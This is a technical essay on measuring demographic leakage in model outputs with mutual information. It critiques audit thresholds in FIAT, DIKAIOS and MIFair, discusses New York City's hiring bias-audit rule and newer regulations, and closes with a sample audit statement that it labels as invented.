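| True accuracy of the attacker | Parity gap if decisions follow its guesses | Minimum leakage (bits) | Held-out people needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.029 | 150 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 0.0072 | 620 |
| 52% | 0.04 | 0.0012 | 3,900 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 15,500 |

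If an attacker is right about exactly half of 15,500 people, the 95% upper confidence limit on its accuracy is 50.7%, but that limit applies only to this frozen attacker. In the earlier Gaussian example with 1,000 coordinates, a classifier trained on 10,000 people is right 52.3% of the time, while the best possible attacker is right 55.6% of the time. Testing the classifier on a million more people would measure its 52.3% accuracy precisely but would not show that a better attacker could gain another 3.3 points. Subsampling checks, which Abdelaleem and colleagues use to flag unreliable estimates, do not help when every subset also gives an estimate near zero.

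An audit needs a larger random sample when a protected group is small. To detect a balanced accuracy of 51% for a minority that makes up 1% of the population, an auditor needs about 3,900 members of that minority. A random sample would have to include about 390,000 people to contain that many, so recruiting directly from the minority is far cheaper.

A failed attack can bound what any attacker could learn if the auditor accepts further assumptions. Diaz and colleagues prove such bounds for a network with one hidden layer, assuming that training finds the best possible weights. The bounds depend heavily on the Barron constant, which measures how hard a function is for such a network to approximate. They calculate this constant for linear classifiers on Gaussian data and acknowledge that their bounds are not tight. For the outputs of a large neural network, the auditor would have to assume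 a value for the constant, and a codebook would violate any reasonable assumption.

### A threshold of 40% of the entropy

Some audit systems turn an estimate into a pass or a fail. In *FIAT*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2022) propose a system for auditing data before a company sends it abroad. The system compares the estimated mutual information with a threshold, and they suggest that release is safe when the estimate is below 40% of the attribute's entropy.

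A threshold of 40% of the attribute's entropy allows a leak of 0.4 bits for a balanced binary attribute. By Fano's inequality, a leak of this size is compatible with an attacker who is right 85% of the time and with a parity gap of 0.71. Such a threshold is even more permissive for attributes with many values. If the attribute combines sex with four equally common age bands, its entropy is 3 bits and the threshold is 1.2 bits, so an output that reveals everyone's sex, which takes 1 bit, would pass.

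Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold from an experiment on census data. They compressed nine permitted features, such as occupation and education, into one to eight numbers. They then trained a small network to predict age, marital status, relationship and race from those numbers. With fewer than eight numbers, the network was less accurate than always guessing the most common value on almost every attribute. With eight numbers or the original features, it was more accurate than such guessing by about 5 to 7 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that stronger models could predict better, so the experiment gives only a lower limit on the risk.

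Accuracy is also the wrong measure when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose 15% of people belong to a minority, and a model gives a low score to half of the population, including every member of the minority. Only 30% of the people with low scores belong to the minority, so an attacker still does best by guessing the majority for everyone, which is 85% accurate with or without the scores. Yet a lender that approves only people with high scores would approve 59% of the majority and nobody from the minority. The scores leak 0.17 bits, or 28% of the entropy of group membership, so they would pass the 40% test.

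*DIKAIOS* (Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet, 2022) corrects for this imbalance by changing the attacker's probability cut-off for naming the minority from its default of 50%. In the example, an attacker who assigns everyone with a low score to the minority has a balanced accuracy of 79%. The paper chooses the cut-off on separate data, so the attacker cannot fit it to the test results.

FIAT lets others check that a data owner hasn't lied about the result. The owner publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing the data. For 1,500 records, creating the proof took about two minutes and checking it took two seconds. The proof guarantees that the owner computed the agreed estimate on the committed data, but not that the true mutual information is below that estimate.

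### Mutual information for discrete predictions

Estimation is much easier when the auditor needs to cover only a discrete prediction. *MIFair* (2026), by Monnier, George and colleagues, estimates mutual information from the frequency of each combination of attribute and prediction. Monnier and colleagues reject MINE partly because it estimates a lower bound, which can underestimate the dependence. Their approach also covers several notions of fairness. For demographic parity, it measures the mutual information between the attribute and the prediction. To compare accuracy between groups, it replaces the prediction with whether the prediction is correct.

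Xu gives the upward bias of such frequency-based estimates as about (K − 1)(M − 1)/(2n) nats for K groups, M possible predictions and n people. For eight groups, a yes-or-no decision and 10,000 people, that is 0.0005 bits. Overestimating is the safer error for an auditor, but an upper confidence limit still requires the methods for finite outputs.

Monnier and colleagues use their measure to train fairer models as well as to evaluate them. On the same census data, split into eight groups by three binary attributes, training more strongly against dependence brought the parity gap between every pair of groups within 0.2, which they say is often considered acceptable in practice. Between two equally large groups, a gap of 0.2 still leaks at least 0.029 bits and lets an attacker guess a person's group correctly 60% of the time.

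A low mutual information estimate can also hide differences between small groups. In a comparison with 20 groups, Monnier and colleagues added up how far each group's approval rate was from the overall rate. At the strongest setting they report, their model had a total of 0.191 and a mutual information of 0.0045. A competing method had a smaller total, 0.081, but a higher mutual information, 0.0054. The two measures can rank models differently because only mutual information weights groups by size. The competing model's smaller total came with lower accuracy, 60% compared with 79%.

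The result also covers only the form of prediction that the auditor measured. During training, MIFair averages the model's predicted probabilities within each group. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone in group 0, and 10% for half of group 1 and 90% for the other half. Both groups average 50%, so the measure is zero. But if the lender releases the probabilities, anyone who sees them can tell which group each applicant is in. And if the lender approves applicants above 60%, it will approve half of group 1 and nobody in group 0.

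### Repeated outputs and new populations

People often receive more than one output. Repeating a score for an unchanged record reveals nothing new, but each score from a changing record can add evidence. If twelve monthly scores each leak 0.01 bits and are independent given the person's group, together they may leak up to 0.12 bits, which would raise the largest possible parity gap from 0.12 to 0.40. Without that independence, they may leak more than the sum, as in the lender's XOR example. FIAT has no safeguard against this, because its audit record replaces the previous value with the new one instead of adding them.

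It is sounder to treat everything a person receives over a stated period as a single output. The auditor should also keep all of a person's records on the same side of the split between training and held-out data. Otherwise, an attacker could recognise a person from the training data and recall their group, and the audit would mistake this for leakage to someone who had never seen that person's records.

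The sample size for detecting an attacker is also the number of people, not the number of letters. Suppose an audit uses ten letters to each of 1,550 people, and the attacker is either right about all ten of a person's letters or wrong about all ten. The 15,500 letters then provide no more evidence than 1,550 letters to different people. The smallest accuracy that the audit would detect with 80% probability is about 53%, compared with 51% if all 15,500 letters were to different people.

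Leakage can also change without any change to the model. Suppose a lender approves everyone in a northern district and nobody in a southern one. In the audited city, half of each group lives in each district, so the decisions leak nothing. In another city with equally large groups, 80% of one group and 20% of the other live in the north, so the same rule leaks 0.28 bits and has a parity gap of 0.6. Aalmoes and colleagues found that, for models trained with two fairness methods, the risk of revealing an attribute varied greatly with each group's share of the dataset. An audit statement should therefore give the population and dates of its sample.

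### What audit rules ask for

In New York City, employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The audit must calculate an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023). The required calculations cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but do not include mutual information.

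Section 5-301 of the Rules of the City of New York, *Bias Audit*, sets no minimum impact ratio, but Aalmoes and colleagues describe 80% as the typical industry standard. The same ratio can correspond to very different amounts of leakage, as the next table shows for groups of equal size.

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Parity gap | Leakage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 4% | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |
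| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0073 |
| 90% and 72% | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.039 |

The rule does not require confidence intervals. In one of its examples, an employer selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, for an impact ratio of 0.979. The difference is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 points in favour of women to 5 in favour of men. In another example, a group of four men has a scoring rate of 75% and an impact ratio of 1.00. With one fewer high score, the ratio would fall to 0.67. Auditors may leave out groups smaller than 2% of the data, but these four men are 2.4% of the 168 applicants.

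For tools that give scores, ADP TotalSource (2026) explains that the scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the sample's median. An impact ratio based on these rates can miss a complete leak. In the earlier example with scores of −1 or +1 in one group and −2 or +2 in the other, the impact ratio is 1.00, although the scores reveal everyone's group.

Pooling jobs can also cancel out differences between groups. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of tools that pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. If a tool selects 60% of one group and 40% of the other for one job, and does the reverse for a second job with as many applicants, the pooled impact ratio is 1.00. Within each job it is 0.67, and each decision leaks 0.029 bits to anyone who knows which job the person applied for.

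An employer that passed the city's audit may also have faced little scrutiny from the regulator. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews.

Requirements elsewhere are changing quickly. Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Colorado's draft rules on automated decisions keep an effective date of January 1, 2027. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asks the state for at least twelve more months. In the European Union, credit scoring becomes a high-risk use of AI in December 2027. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test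 im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026), the professional association ISACA is urging lenders to test for bias now because retraining a model takes months. An auditor should report a mutual information estimate in addition to the figures the applicable law requires.

### Wording an audit statement

Suppose an auditor has tested a lender's letters and found no leakage about sex. The following statement would be indefensible:

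> The mutual information between the model's letters and applicants' sex is zero. We certify that the model does not reveal or use their sex and that it treats men and women fairly.

The first sentence presents an estimate as the true value. The second treats a failure to find dependence as proof that there is none. It also makes claims about how the model works and whether it is fair, which the audit did not test. A model could use sex to correct a biased input and produce letters that are independent of sex. It could also produce independent letters while making more mistakes about women.

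A defensible statement names the outputs, people and attackers, and describes the leaks that the test could have missed. With invented results, it could read:

> We tested letters sent to 31,000 applicants in one country between January and June, half of them women, and treated all letters to one person as a single output. We trained two attackers, a logistic regression and a language model, on half of the applicants and tested them on the other half. We chose the language model for the final test before seeing the test results. It identified applicants' sex correctly 50.2% of the time, with a 95% upper confidence limit of 50.9%. When we shuffled the applicants' sex at random, the accuracy was at least as high in 31% of shuffles. In tests with planted leaks, our procedure reliably found single-word differences that leaked 0.005 bits or more and combinations of two features that leaked 0.05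 bits or more, but it missed a 1-bit leak based on a secret hash. We found no evidence that the letters leak applicants' sex, but because our procedure can miss large leaks, we cannot give a useful upper limit on what the letters reveal to other attackers. These results do not cover other outputs, later versions of the model or other populations. We can give a limit only for the approval decision, where men's and women's approval rates in this population differ by at most 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence.
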